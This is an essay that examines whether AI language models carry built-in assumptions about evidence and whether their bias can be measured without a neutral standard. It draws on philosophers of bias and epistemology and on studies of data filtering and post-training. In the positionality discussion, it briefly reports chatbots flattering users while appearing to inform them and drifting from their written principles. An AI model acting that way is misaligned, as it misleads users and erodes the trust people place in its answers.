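# Whether AI systems embed assumptions about knowledge, and whether their bias can be measured without a neutral standard

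## The two claims and the terms they use

Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Many people now ask chatbots questions they once took to a search engine, a newspaper or a doctor, and those who dislike the answers often call the chatbot biased. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what "biased" means here and whether anyone can measure such bias.

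Suppose a model says a disputed statement is 70% likely to be true. The public in the user's country splits 50/50 on the statement, specialists in the subject put it at 90%, and the public in another country comes out at 30%. The model's answer is 20 points too high compared with the national public, 20 points too low compared with the specialists, and 40 points too high compared with the foreign public. Only the standard of comparison changes, so a critic who thinks the model leans towards the statement and a critic who thinks it leans away can each support their view with a correct calculation.

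Bias here means a systematic departure from a standard, so one answer is little evidence of it. The same gap would have to recur across many similar statements, perhaps several hundred. A standard is whatever someone compares the output with, such as the truth, a norm, a stated purpose or a population's average. Calculating the gap also involves a choice, because the share of people who believe a statement is a different kind of quantity from a probability. Anyone who compares a 50/50 split in public opinion with a model's answer of 70% is assuming that the model's confidence should roughly match the share of people who believe the statement.

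Arguments about such cases often combine two claims. The embedding claim is that every AI system has an epistemic baseline, a set of starting assumptions that in effect determine what it counts as evidence, a credible source or an expert. This does not require that anyone wrote the assumptions down or that the system holds opinions. The missing-standard claim is that bias can only be defined against a neutral standard, one that favours no party to the dispute, and that no such standard exists.

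Either claim can be true without the other. The builders of a weather-forecasting model have to decide which stations to trust and how far back the records are reliable, so their model has an epistemic baseline. It is still easy to check whether the model predicts too much rain, because its admirers and critics accept the same rain gauge readings. A program that answers every question with a random percentage contains no assumptions about evidence or experts, and its answers will average 50%. But people who disagree about the morality of abortion might still have no standard they all regard as neutral for deciding whether 50% is too high or too low.

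The two claims are easy to conflate because the embedding claim seems to lead to the missing-standard claim. If every system rests on assumptions, so does any system or panel of experts chosen as judge. But the missing-standard claim follows only if a judge with assumptions cannot be neutral between the particular parties being judged. A referee, for example, has views on many things but may have none about which team should win.

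In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) make the clearest recent case for the missing-standard claim, though in a narrower form. They accept that a decision-making system can be biased, because a law or a benchmark supplies an outside standard. But they argue that a chatbot in general conversation makes no decision for an auditor to check and offers no alternative output for comparison. They prefer to speak of its positionality, the particular position from which something is said. Their point about comparison is weakened by the fact that anyone can ask a chatbot the same question twice with one detail changed. They also grant that bias is measurable in limited tests, such as inserting different pronouns into a template document.

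### Neutral, correct and agreed standards

People often use "neutral" to mean "correct" or "agreed", but a standard can be one of these without being the others. A neutral standard favours no party, a correct one gives the right answer, and an agreed one has the consent of everyone involved. Tossing a coin between two sides is neutral but doesn't show who is right. The actual shape of the Earth is the correct standard for statements about the Earth's shape, and it entirely favours one side. Two newspapers could agree to settle a factual dispute by opinion poll, but their agreed standard would have no particular connection to the truth.

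In the opening case, 50% looks neutral because it is midway between belief and disbelief. The specialists' 90% is the natural candidate for the correct figure, although specialists can be wrong. Quite possibly nobody has agreed to either figure. This is why Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, warns that a model may look politically biased merely because it rejects a falsehood, when its answer favours one party but is also right. Neuman adds that every charge of bias presupposes some baseline. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether the baseline has to be neutral.

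People can also all agree on a standard that is wrong. Developers train and test a system against recorded answers, which they call its "ground truth". Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, give the example of a university that predicts which students will succeed. If the records of past success include informal assessments by prejudiced people, a system that matches the records perfectly will reproduce those prejudices, and comparing it with its ground truth would not reveal the fault.

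Some researchers try to measure bias without deciding which answers are correct. *Poli-Bias* (2026) scores a model's answers about international conflicts by how evenly they treat the two sides, which doesn't require knowing which country is in the right. It checks whether an answer calls one side's killings "collateral damage" and the other's "civilian casualties", gives one side five detailed legal arguments and the other two brief points, or holds the two sides to different legal and evidential rules. But equal treatment is itself a standard that people can dispute, because when one side has done far worse, an answer that describes both in equally grave terms scores well and misinforms the reader.

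### Bias as departure from a standard

The definition of bias as departure from a standard draws heavily on Danks and London's *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017). They set aside the word's negative connotations and use what they call an older, more neutral sense. An estimate has a statistical bias when it departs from a statistical standard, such as the true value in a population. A judgment has a moral bias when it departs from a moral norm, and legal bias is departure from what the law requires. Fazelpour and Danks later added that the departure must be systematic, which rules out one-off errors. The philosopher Thomas Kelly's account of bias also starts from departures from norms.

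The same thing can then be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Danks and London imagine a self-driving car meant for the whole United States but trained only on data from Pittsburgh. The car may show no statistical bias relative to driving in Pittsburgh, but it is biased relative to driving in the country as a whole, because it has learned local customs as if they were general ones. Here the intended use determines the standard, and few people would think the choice arbitrary.

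Showing that a statistical bias is also a moral one requires more than statistics. In the American figures that Danks and London cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both proportions differ from women's share of the population. Whether either difference is wrong depends on how people enter the profession, including any history of discrimination, and on a moral view about how jobs ought to be distributed.

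Standards can also conflict. A developer might train a system for allocating healthcare on data altered to reflect a fairer distribution than the present one, deliberately making the system statistically biased so that it doesn't preserve an injustice. Or the law may forbid using a characteristic that improves predictions, so that the developer must either breach the legal standard or accept statistical error. Since no system in that position can be unbiased by every standard, Danks and London conclude that calling a system biased is "uninformative" until the accuser names the standard and says why departing from it is objectionable.

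In an earlier and still influential definition from 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum described computer systems as biased when they "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some individuals or groups in favour of others. Because this definition includes unfairness, showing bias means showing a wrong, and a difference between a system's outputs and a population average is not enough. Danks and London's definition leaves open whether the departure is bad, and "bias" has their sense in what follows.

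Researchers now use both meanings, sometimes within a few paragraphs. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes the 1996 definition and then measures "deviation bias", the gap between a model's output and real-world distributions. It treats those distributions as a descriptive baseline and expressly not as a target. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) defines bias as departure from responses that are "intended, justified, or normatively fair". A response can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others, since a developer may intend an unfair answer. Murray-Rust and colleagues report a review by Ghosh and Wilson in which 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI and language models failed to establish a working definition. Some of the apparent disagreement over whether models are biased probably results only from different or missing definitions.

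### Where assumptions enter a language model

At each step of building a language model, somebody decides which text or answers to favour. Developers first choose the text, and most draw at least partly on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that the archive favours wikis, news sites and blogs and skews heavily towards English. Developers can also deliberately favour other text. For the German-first model in *From Data to Device* (2026), filters for language, profanity and text with little content cut the material from 4.83 trillion words to 0.94 trillion.

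Views about credibility are easiest to see in filtering. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents a large collection of openly licensed text, describes the aim of such filtering as keeping high-quality text "under some notion of quality". *TBDFiltering* (2026), by Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues at Google, gives one such notion in full by printing the instructions a language model received for scoring web text from 0 to 5. Grammar and clarity carry 40% of the weight, informational value another 40%, and safety and reliability the remaining 20%. For safety and reliability, the model is told to mark down "conspiracy theories, pseudoscience" and blatant misinformation. Because scoring billions of documents would cost too much, the method scores samples from clusters of similar documents and applies the results to the rest, so a page's score can depend on other pages in its cluster.

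Few people would want the opposite instruction, but the scoring model must already have some way of telling science from pseudoscience, and its verdicts shape what the next model learns from. The choice of examples can also embed an assumption. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes an Arabic model whose builders taught their filters what good text looks like by labeling certain curated datasets as high-quality. On one test set, two of the three filters did not correctly identify any of the high-quality examples.

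Filters can also carry assumptions that nobody intended. Murray-Rust and colleagues recount that the makers of C4, a widely used collection of web text, tried to remove harmful content, but their filter removed African-American English and text by or about LGBTQ people. Ziems and colleagues cite a similar finding that filters that use Wikipedia and popular web pages as the standard for quality tend to favor text from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

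Post-training comes next and shapes how a model answers. In a common version, raters compare pairs of answers and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. The raters may be few or unusual. Peking University hired 28 of them for one dataset, according to Ziems and colleagues. A volunteer project called OpenAssistant attracted more than 13,000 contributors, but 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. Some developers also write guidelines and have a model revise its answers to fit them. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, did this in 2022 with principles taken partly from the United Nations' declaration of human rights. Ziems and colleagues object that such sources are framed in terms of individual rights and may not represent other ethical traditions.

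The remaining steps happen after training. A system prompt is a set of instructions from the developer that accompanies each conversation, and most companies keep theirs secret. Retrieval means looking up documents before answering, so the ranking of search results affects what evidence the model uses. A company can change either in an afternoon, whereas the training text changes slowly. Two products that run on the same model may therefore have different epistemic baselines, and an audit of one is weak evidence about the other.

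### Weak and strong embedding claims

These details make it hard to deny the weak embedding claim that some assumptions about evidence and sources are always at work in a language model. Learning theory also supports this claim, since no system can generalise from examples without an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that let it draw conclusions about new cases from those it has seen. Fazelpour and Danks make a related point about values. Developers almost always tune an algorithm to do well on some measure, and choosing the measure means treating one kind of success as more important than another. The weak claim also holds for the weather model, and it is not by itself a reason to trust either system less.

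A strong embedding claim is that the assumptions amount to a contestable theory of knowledge, a set of answers about what and whom to believe that a reasonable person could reject. Loi comes close to defending this claim in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), arguing that implicit "epistemic policies" govern how models assign credibility and that every model must have one. Rating an argument the same whoever makes it is one such policy. Loi thinks it is right for a mathematical proof, which a competent reader can check without knowing the author, but wrong for testimony, where the listener cannot check the claim and must judge it by the speaker's expertise and motives. When a conservative institute argues for a carbon tax, the fact that it was expected to argue the opposite is itself evidence that a model ignoring names would miss.

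That argument shows that every way of handling sources is a substantive choice, but not that a given model's choices are consistent. In Loi's tests, one model ended some conversations by endorsing the rule that only reasoning and evidence should count, and ended another by stressing the importance of considering the source. Loi reads this as a lack of principle, which seems right, and it means that "theory" overstates what the model has.

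Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reject the strong claim because, they argue, a language model forms no beliefs. In their description, it produces text by repeatedly drawing the next word or word-fragment from learned probabilities, and nothing in that procedure distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. If they are right, a model has no theory of knowledge because it has no view of anything. Their description fits a model that has had only its initial training better than one later rewarded for accurate answers, since the later training changes the probabilities.

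The dispute about belief also matters less here than it first appears to. An epistemic baseline is what a system's outputs in effect treat as credible, and Loi uses words like "belief" for models only to describe their responses. The argument made by Quattrociocchi and colleagues does not affect the weak claim, because the probabilities come from text that somebody chose and filtered. For the strong claim to hold, a model would have to favour the same kinds of source and evidence across topics, languages and wordings, consistently enough that a critic could write the rule down and argue with it.

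## Whether the concept of bias needs a neutral standard

Written out in steps, the missing-standard claim is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. To call a system biased is to say that it departs systematically from a standard.
2. The charge is warranted only if that standard is neutral.
3. No neutral standard exists.
4. Therefore no charge of bias is warranted.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Most people should want to, because the argument isn't specific to AI, and the same reasoning would imply that a loaded die or a bribed referee isn't biased. The argument also gives a company no grounds for calling its chatbot unbiased, since being unbiased would also require a standard to keep to. Narrower versions of the argument, limited to questions of value or to open-ended conversation, are harder to dismiss.

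### Kelly's norm-theoretic account

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly defends the idea that bias is departure from a standard. On his "norm-theoretic account", the kind of bias people object to involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". The norm has to be genuine, meaning that it applies to the person or thing in question. A mere convention or statistical average is not enough. A 2023 review of the book in Public Discourse illustrates this with a criminal court, whose standard is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The court is biased if its mistakes follow a pattern, for instance because the judge assumes that defendants of one race are probably guilty, but not if it makes scattered mistakes because of faulty evidence.

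The court's standard favours innocent defendants over guilty ones, and no guilty defendant can reasonably complain about that. So a standard can support a charge of bias without being neutral between the parties. If the standard counts as neutral because it doesn't determine in advance which defendants are guilty, then truth is also neutral before the facts are known, and neutral standards exist for factual disputes. On either meaning of "neutral", one of the argument's premises is false for questions of fact.

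Which norm applies can depend on a person's role. Kelly imagines Frieda, who is certain before a trial that the defendant is guilty. She is biased if she is the judge, because a judge has to wait for the evidence, but not if she is a witness who saw the crime. Similarly, if a chatbot writes a campaign speech for one user and a summary of the campaign for another, one-sidedness is a fault only in the summary.

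Kelly also recognises a non-pejorative sense of "bias". A coin that lands heads 60% of the time is biased because it departs from the standard set by a fair coin, but calling it biased isn't a criticism. Acting on a bias can also be right even when the bias departs from a genuine norm. Public Discourse gives the example of a basketball referee who ought to make biased calls because terrorists will murder his family unless he fixes the game.

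In *Comments on Kelly* (2025), Berker doubts that "bias" has any non-pejorative sense. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that some uses of the word are correct even though they imply no criticism. This dispute matters little for AI, because if Berker is right, statisticians are using "bias" as a technical term that differs from the everyday word, and they can still measure departures from a standard.

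Counterexamples are a more serious problem for Kelly's account. Johnson (2024) points out in *Varieties of Bias* that a person who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" departs systematically from a standard of correctness but isn't biased. Reviewers have raised similar cases, such as a referee who misunderstands a rule and misapplies it to both teams equally often. He is incompetent but favours neither team. Kelly replies that he is offering a sharpened concept for use in theory, which may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases. That is a fair reply about mispronunciation, but a referee's calls are among the most central cases of possible bias.

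None of these cases undermines the missing-standard argument, which requires only that every bias is a departure from a standard and so allows for departures that aren't biases. They do matter for measurement, because a researcher who relied on Kelly's formula alone would have to call a chatbot's systematic errors in long division bias. Bias also seems to require a direction, a tendency to favour one thing over another.

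### Why each side thinks the other is biased

Kelly argues that people's views about who is biased depend on their views about the subject itself. Suppose Ana believes that rent control reduces the supply of housing and Ben believes that it doesn't. Bias is repeated error in the same direction, so a newspaper that keeps reporting shortages under rent control looks biased to Ben but accurate to Ana. They may be equally intelligent and have read the same studies. As long as they hold these views, each has grounds to think the other biased, and a charge of bias will usually bring a countercharge.

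People also have what psychologists call a bias blind spot. When they look for bias in themselves, they check against their own norms, so they find that they comply. The Public Discourse reviewer, who opposes abortion, recalls a colleague who couldn't see how he could teach the subject fairly. When he asked whether she would have the same doubt about a teacher who supported abortion rights, she said that was different.

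A charge of bias can be warranted even if it doesn't persuade the accused. If Ben is right about rent control and has good evidence, his complaint about the newspaper is correct whether or not Ana accepts it. Their dispute therefore doesn't show that a charge of bias needs a neutral standard, even if only such a standard could settle the dispute to the satisfaction of both. Kelly goes further in *Bias Defended* (2024), defending the claim that an unbiased believer is generally better placed than a biased one to withstand doubts that arise from disagreement.

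A reviewer of the book objects with the case of a man who has a perfectly reliable inner compass but no evidence that he has one. Blindfolded and spun around, he points north correctly ten times, but nobody tells him the results. He seems no more rational than a lucky guesser. This is a good objection, and it means that being unbiased doesn't by itself entitle anyone to confidence. But the man lacks only his test results, and somebody with an ordinary compass could supply them, whether or not that compass was neutral between people who disagree about where north is. In practice, chatbot auditors should settle on a standard before looking at the answers, because otherwise their own opinions will affect which answers look wrong.

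### Bias as broken symmetry

Later in the book, Kelly observes that typical biases involve treating like cases differently. *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025), a review from Morgan State University, turns this observation into a definition of bias for AI as a "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". This definition correctly classes the muddled referee as unbiased, since the referee treats both teams the same. The review objects that Danks and London's broader definition would count any crime as a bias, as well as an athlete's failure to qualify for a team.

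Asymmetry is not bad in itself. The world is lopsided in many ways, so a system with no asymmetries would describe it badly. The review gives three reasons a bias can be unacceptable: it makes the system misrepresent something, it leads to an unfair distribution, or it breaks a valid rule of procedure, such as a rule of logic or a policy the organisation has adopted. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same bias. For example, a model of consumer preferences trained on data with too few women will describe women's behaviour wrongly and serve them worse than men.

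Symmetry requires someone to decide which cases are alike and in what respect, so it may not be a neutral standard, even though a demand for equal treatment doesn't name a winner. The phrase "contextually relevant" leaves that decision unstated. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) gives an example from 2020, when Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order and then fell behind in hiring teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. In American census data, 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people have surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people.

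Alphabetical order was an unfair way to share out scarce teachers, even though it is as even-handed by design as any rule could be. Stinson also describes supervising a university exam in a hall assigned alphabetically to about 80 students whose surnames began with Z, all but one of them Asian. The desks and lighting were as good as in the other halls, so nobody was worse off. The two cases differ in whether the sorting affected something the students were owed. In the Toronto case, the standard was that each child should get the same schooling. The school boards presumably accepted that standard themselves, and judging the case did not require one acceptable to every possible party.

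### Antony's puzzle

A more general worry is that if everyone judges from some position, then everyone is biased, and it is hard to say what is wrong with bias. The philosopher Louise Antony named this puzzle the bias paradox in her 1993 essay "Quine as Feminist", and she restates it in *The Importance of Being Partial* (2022). In the 1980s, feminist scholars argued that privileged men had mistaken their own outlook for an impartial one, and many of these scholars concluded that impartiality was an impossible ideal. But their criticism of male bias seemed to rest on that same ideal. Heikes (2004) argues in *The bias paradox* that the problem extends beyond feminism to anyone who denies that absolute impartiality is possible but still wants to say that some outlooks are better than others.

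Antony argues that bias is a problem only when it leads people away from the truth. Any finite amount of evidence is consistent with infinitely many hypotheses (the problem of underdetermination), so people need biases to narrow the options before they can reach a conclusion. Some of these biases help them find the truth. Children, for example, learn the grammar of their language by about the age of four from speech that fits many possible grammars, and Antony follows the linguist Noam Chomsky in thinking that they must be born with assumptions about what languages are like. Scientists likewise prefer simpler theories, although they cannot prove that nature is simple.

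Johnson has developed this into a rival to Kelly's account. On the "functional" view, a bias is whatever leads a system to one conclusion when its evidence leaves several open. The human visual system assumes that light comes from above, so people see a suitably shaded circle on a page as a bump. The assumption is wrong in this case, because the page is flat, but it is usually right in sunlight. A deep-sea creature that lived above glowing cracks in the sea floor would do better to assume that light comes from below.

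This definition doesn't mention a standard, so it contradicts the first step of the missing-standard argument. But Johnson accepts that the functional view requires a further theory to separate good biases from bad ones, so a critic who wants to object to a bias will still need a standard. Kelly also argues, in *In Defense of Bias*, that many typical biases are not best understood as responses to underdetermination. One example would be a judge who convicts despite conclusive evidence of innocence, because that evidence supports only one verdict.

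In the 2022 lecture, Antony says that the same bias can be good or bad depending on the environment. People tend to assume that members of a category share a hidden nature. For example, they readily agree that ticks carry Lyme disease, although only a tiny fraction do. This habit is often harmless and efficient, but Antony argues that it led many Americans to false beliefs about Muslims after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

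Anyone who tries to work out which biases lead to the truth will rely on biases of their own, but this doesn't make Antony's answer circular, because a check only has to be free of the assumption it is checking. Someone who wonders whether the shaded circle is really a bump can run a finger over the page, and touch doesn't depend on any assumption about where light comes from. Scheman (2013) makes a different criticism, reading Antony as placing scientific method beyond political criticism on the ground that it leads to truth. Anyone who thinks the choice of methods is itself political will say that Antony has assumed the common ground that was in dispute.

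A later article, *Bias Paradox*, tries to dissolve the puzzle by distinguishing two kinds of justification. A belief is subjectively justified if it fits with what the person already believes, and objectively justified if that fit tends to lead to the truth. Everyone can then reason from their own starting point, and some starting points can still be better than others. Like Antony's answer, this one uses truth rather than neutrality as the standard. The philosopher Milo Phillips-Brown instead appeals to the purpose that a system serves.

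Truth alone does not quite rule out bias, however. Antony thinks "Most women value family over career" is probably true in a society that makes women but not men choose between the two. But offering it to explain why elite universities have few women scientists suggests that women's nature is responsible and draws attention away from the forced choice. A chatbot could give the same explanation without stating anything false, so checking it for bias would mean checking what its answer implies about causes as well as what it states.

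Antony still requires inquirers to be neutral, in that they should have nothing to gain from one result over another. This is why tobacco companies should not fund research on smoking. By that test, a company is badly placed to audit its own chatbot, whatever standard it uses.

### Positionality in place of bias

Murray-Rust and colleagues make a narrower version of the missing-standard argument, in which "biased" is shorthand for "biased relative to some standard." When a program ranks job applicants or approves loans, a law or a benchmark supplies that standard. In open conversation, they argue, nothing does. A distinctive voice is often what a reader values, and they compare judging a model's cultural output to asking whether *Anna Karenina* is a better novel than *Jane Eyre*.

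Researchers often leave the standard out. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed roughly ten years of papers from four leading venues for research on AI and language. They found that 82% of the papers had no working definition of bias, only a mathematical or technical definition. In an influential 2020 survey, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had already urged researchers to say what they meant by bias, apparently to little effect. Ghosh and Wilson give two inconsistent counts of how many of the papers without a working definition are from the last five years (94 of 155, and 74 of 136), but both are more than half. Their sample is incomplete because they screened only the first 250 search results for two of the four venues.

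A mathematical definition always contains a standard, even if nobody discusses it. In the formal version of its definition, *AMBEDKAR* counts a model as biased if, for some set S of inputs,

D_model(y | x ∈ S) ≠ D_reference(y | x ∈ S),

where the left side is the distribution of answers the model gives, the right side is the distribution it ought to give, and the difference is structured and repeatable. Everything that people argue about is on the right side, and mathematics can't fill it in. Neuman lists some candidates: equal treatment, proportional representation, individual desert, historical repair, need and expected welfare. A model that satisfies one of these will often violate another.

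Murray-Rust and colleagues propose asking where a chatbot speaks from instead of whether it is biased. Their term for this, "positionality," comes from feminist philosophy, including standpoint theory, which holds that people's social position affects what they can know. Social scientists use the term in published statements about how their background bears on their research. A position in this sense is relative to a subject and an audience and can shift in dialogue, and the person who holds it can state it and has to answer for it. The researchers concede that a chatbot cannot answer for anything, but they want to apply the idea anyway because people treat chatbots as speakers and believe them more than they should.

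The paper contrasts three views of whose perspective a language model's output reflects. Companies present models as even-handed instruments with no position, which would be a view from nowhere. Neuman suggests that they might offer a view from everywhere. The philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice as if they did not know their own class, race or sex, and Neuman thinks a language model could approach the same impartiality by instead combining what people of every kind have written. Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that this "everywhere" is really somewhere, because it always depends on a particular collection of text, particular raters and a particular company's instructions. Neuman partly agrees, warning that a model whose output consistently appeals to rights and inclusion may reflect the professional culture of universities and technology companies, and that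 calling it unbiased would make one morality the standard for judging all the others.

To identify the standpoint a model's outputs reflect, the paper divides the model into layers. It then examines who made each layer and from what position, what they intended, and what the system actually does. The table gives examples.

| Layer | Creators | Intended behaviour | Actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
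| The world's texts | Authors who knew nothing of the model | What each author meant to convey | Effects nobody meant, as well as deliberate deception |
| Training text | People who choose sources and filters | Rules on what to include | Loss of dialects, outdated knowledge |
| Post-training | Raters and safety teams | Written principles for the model | Flattery of users, failure to follow the principles |
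| System prompt | Product teams | An identity, values and a style | The model's usual position showing through an assigned character |
| Application | Interface designers and subject experts | Human-like cues, personalisation | Users relying on an answer because it sounds confident |
| Conversation | The user | A stance or role the user requests | Drift, role-play and persuasion |

Each layer inherits material from the one before, and its makers often try to cover that material up. The paper calls it a rupture when the older material shows through anyway, as when a chatbot reports satire as fact or reproduces training text word for word. It calls it a collapse when what the system does differs so much from what people think it is doing that nobody can infer a position from its answers, as when a chatbot flatters users while appearing to inform them. Murray-Rust and colleagues also notice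 that published statements about creators mostly concern people with little power, such as raters and users, while companies describe their own role through general virtues. Information about actual behaviour comes mostly from outsiders.

Positionality is a better word than bias for some things. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, builds language models from text that the community governs as a treasured possession. The Māori viewpoint is the purpose of the project, so calling it a bias would be odd. The paper also discusses online services that require users to register under their real names. An auditor could check whether such a service wrongly rejects some groups' names more often than others' without asking who decided what counts as a real name or why the service needs one.

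The idea works less well as a replacement for bias, because the paper keeps using standards. The difference between intended and actual behaviour is a departure from a standard that the developer chose. The C4 filter that removed African-American English missed its makers' own target in a consistent direction, and "bias" is a good name for that. The complaint that people believe chatbots too much also implies that there is a right amount to believe them, which presumably depends on how often they are right. The paper also answers the objections that it takes an idea made by and for marginalised people and applies it to corporate products, and that a machine has no position. It replies that it uses the idea to criticise undeserved authority, and that the idea can describe conversations with a model without implying that the model is a speaker. Those replies seem adequate, but they don't show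 that bias in open conversation has no standard.

### Whether inconsistency and error need a neutral standard

Suppose a chatbot is given several hundred paired requests, and it writes satirical poems about one party's politicians but declines to write them about the other's. A critic can object without taking a view on which party is better or whether chatbots should write satire. The objection would no longer apply if the chatbot wrote both poems or refused both. The standard comes from the chatbot's own behaviour and the principle that like cases should be treated alike.

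The critic still has to claim that the cases are alike. If one of the politicians is in hospital after an assassination attempt, a refusal may simply be tactful. People with different values may disagree about whether two cases are alike, but that is a much smaller question, and special circumstances are unlikely to explain the whole pattern across hundreds of pairs. A charge of inconsistency can't establish which of the two treatments was wrong, and it wouldn't catch a chatbot that was consistently unfair.

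The standard for errors of fact is the truth. A chatbot might overstate unemployment by a percentage point under one party's governments and understate it by a point under the other's. The official figures depend on a chosen definition of unemployment, which some people may dislike, but another definition would change the figures for both parties and would be unlikely to explain errors that change direction with the government. A critic can therefore show that the chatbot's figures are slanted without saying anything about what people are owed, so Neuman goes too far in writing that every allegation of bias ultimately invokes some conception of justice.

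Many complaints about chatbots concern what an answer emphasizes, rather than inconsistency or error. Kelly points out that a writer can select true facts to give a misleading account, and in that case the fuller truth is still the standard. But suppose a user asks whether abortion should be legal, and the chatbot gives four paragraphs to bodily autonomy and one to the moral status of the fetus. Every sentence may be true, and the chatbot may answer the same way each time. A critic who says the proportions are wrong has to say what the right ones are, and people who disagree about abortion will disagree about that too. The missing-standard argument is strongest here, but it supports only the conclusion that no verdict on the answer will satisfy both sides, not that no verdict is warranted.

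## Arguments that judging evidence requires prior commitments

The filters, raters and system prompts behind today's chatbots give each of them an epistemic baseline, but that might only be a result of how companies build them. Some philosophers argue that nobody can judge evidence without already trusting something. Most of their arguments predate chatbots and are about people. If they also apply to machines, every chatbot must have a baseline, however carefully it is built.

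### The problem of the criterion

Someone who wants to sort their true beliefs from their false ones needs a method. To find out whether a method works, they have to check that the beliefs it keeps are true and the ones it discards are false. But if they could already do that, they wouldn't need the method. Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, calls this circle "the wheel", after a passage in Montaigne's *Essays*. He contrasts beliefs with a pile of apples, which people can sort because they already know how a bad apple looks and tastes.

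The circle involves two questions: what people know, and how to decide whether they know it. A sceptic says that neither can be answered, because each requires an answer to the other first. Chisholm's "methodists" start with a rule and use it to find out what they know, as John Locke did with the rule that knowledge has to come from sense experience. "Particularists" start with clear cases of knowledge, such as knowing that this is a hand, and look for rules that fit them.

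Chisholm sides with the particularists. He complains that a methodist's rule is sweeping and arbitrary, and that Locke's rule excludes good beliefs along with bad ones. David Hume applied Locke's rule and concluded that people can know about their own sensations but not about trees, houses or one another. Chisholm would rather trust the senses and memory until something about a particular occasion, such as having taken a drug, gives a reason to suspect them. He admits that this begs the question, but he thinks there is no other way to deal with the problem and that scepticism is no better justified.

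Software developers face the same circularity. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a paper on AI and misinformation, argues that designers of a system that flags misinformation can't know that a flagged item is misleading unless they know that the flagging process is reliable, and can't know that the process is reliable unless they know which items are misleading. A particularist would begin with clear cases, such as those on the philosopher Peter Vickers's list of 30 scientific facts he expects to last, which includes that the Sun is a star and that DNA has a double helix structure. The paper objects that such facts are few and mostly apolitical, so a system could get all of them right and still fail on disputed questions. This limits particularism, because clear cases can start an inquiry, but extending them to unclear cases requires a further assumption about how the two resemble each other.

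### Epistemic circularity

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks a similar question about whole sources of belief, such as perception and memory. The obvious way to show that perception is reliable is to collect a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking or listening and count how many are true, but checking those beliefs also requires perception. To check the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, somebody has to look out the window or at a photograph. The successful predictions that perception makes possible don't solve the problem, because people find out whether a prediction came true by observing what happens.

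Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that same source. He thinks it plausible that perception, memory and reasoning are all basic, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

The goldfinch argument isn't circular in the usual way. Its conclusion, that perception is reliable, doesn't appear among its premises, which are all about particular birds and trees. But anyone who accepts those premises is already trusting perception in practice, even if they have never put that trust into words. Alston calls this epistemic circularity and argues that it does less damage than people suppose:

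1. Suppose that a belief based on perception is justified as long as there is no strong reason to doubt it.
2. A person can then be justified in believing that there is a goldfinch outside without first showing that perception is reliable.
3. If most beliefs in a large sample turn out to be true, they support the conclusion that perception is reliable.
4. So a person can become justified in believing that conclusion by means of this argument.

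The argument couldn't persuade someone who distrusted their senses, because that person would reject the premises. It also can't provide what Alston calls fully reflective justification, which requires a person to show that each premise is justified, then do the same for whatever they used to show it, and so on until nothing remains to be justified. No belief can meet that requirement. Alston considers this a blow to philosophers' pride but not a reason for scepticism, since a belief can be justified even if no one has shown that it is.

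The argument's weak point is its first step. A fortune-teller could say the same about beliefs based on tea leaves, and then consult the leaves to confirm that those beliefs are usually right. Alston claims only that circularity is no obstacle if the first step is true. The argument can't show that this step is true of eyesight and false of tea leaves. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* concludes that Alston's view has more serious drawbacks than he thought.

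A chatbot is not a basic source. If a company had a chatbot grade its own answers, a score of 97% would mean very little, but the company could also send someone to a library to check them. Alston's argument implies that auditors have to trust their own eyes and memories, but not that they have to trust the system they are auditing or share its assumptions about the subject.

### Propositions exempt from doubt

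Some assumptions seem more basic than trust in a source. The philosopher G. E. Moore claimed to know for sure that the earth had existed long before he was born. Wittgenstein (1969), in the first-draft notes published as *On Certainty*, objected that Moore was misusing the word "know". Knowing something often means having proper grounds for it, and any grounds Moore could offer might be no more certain than the claim itself.

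Wittgenstein held that people exempt such propositions from doubt because their other doubts depend on them. He compared them to hinges, which must stay put for a door to turn. A historian who doubts the date on a letter can check it against other letters. But if she doubted that the earth existed a century ago, no letter could count as evidence of what happened then.

Wittgenstein also compares these certainties to an axis held in place only by the rotation of the body around it. Wright (2004), in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*, takes the point to be that they have no outside support. Moyal-Sharrock, in *Animal in Epistemology*, considers them unreflective ways of acting rather than beliefs, and argues that they look like beliefs only when philosophers put them into words. Penelope Maddy doubts, in *Wittgenstein on Hinges*, that Wittgenstein had a hinge theory of knowledge,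 but the comparison with a door could be right even if he had no such theory.

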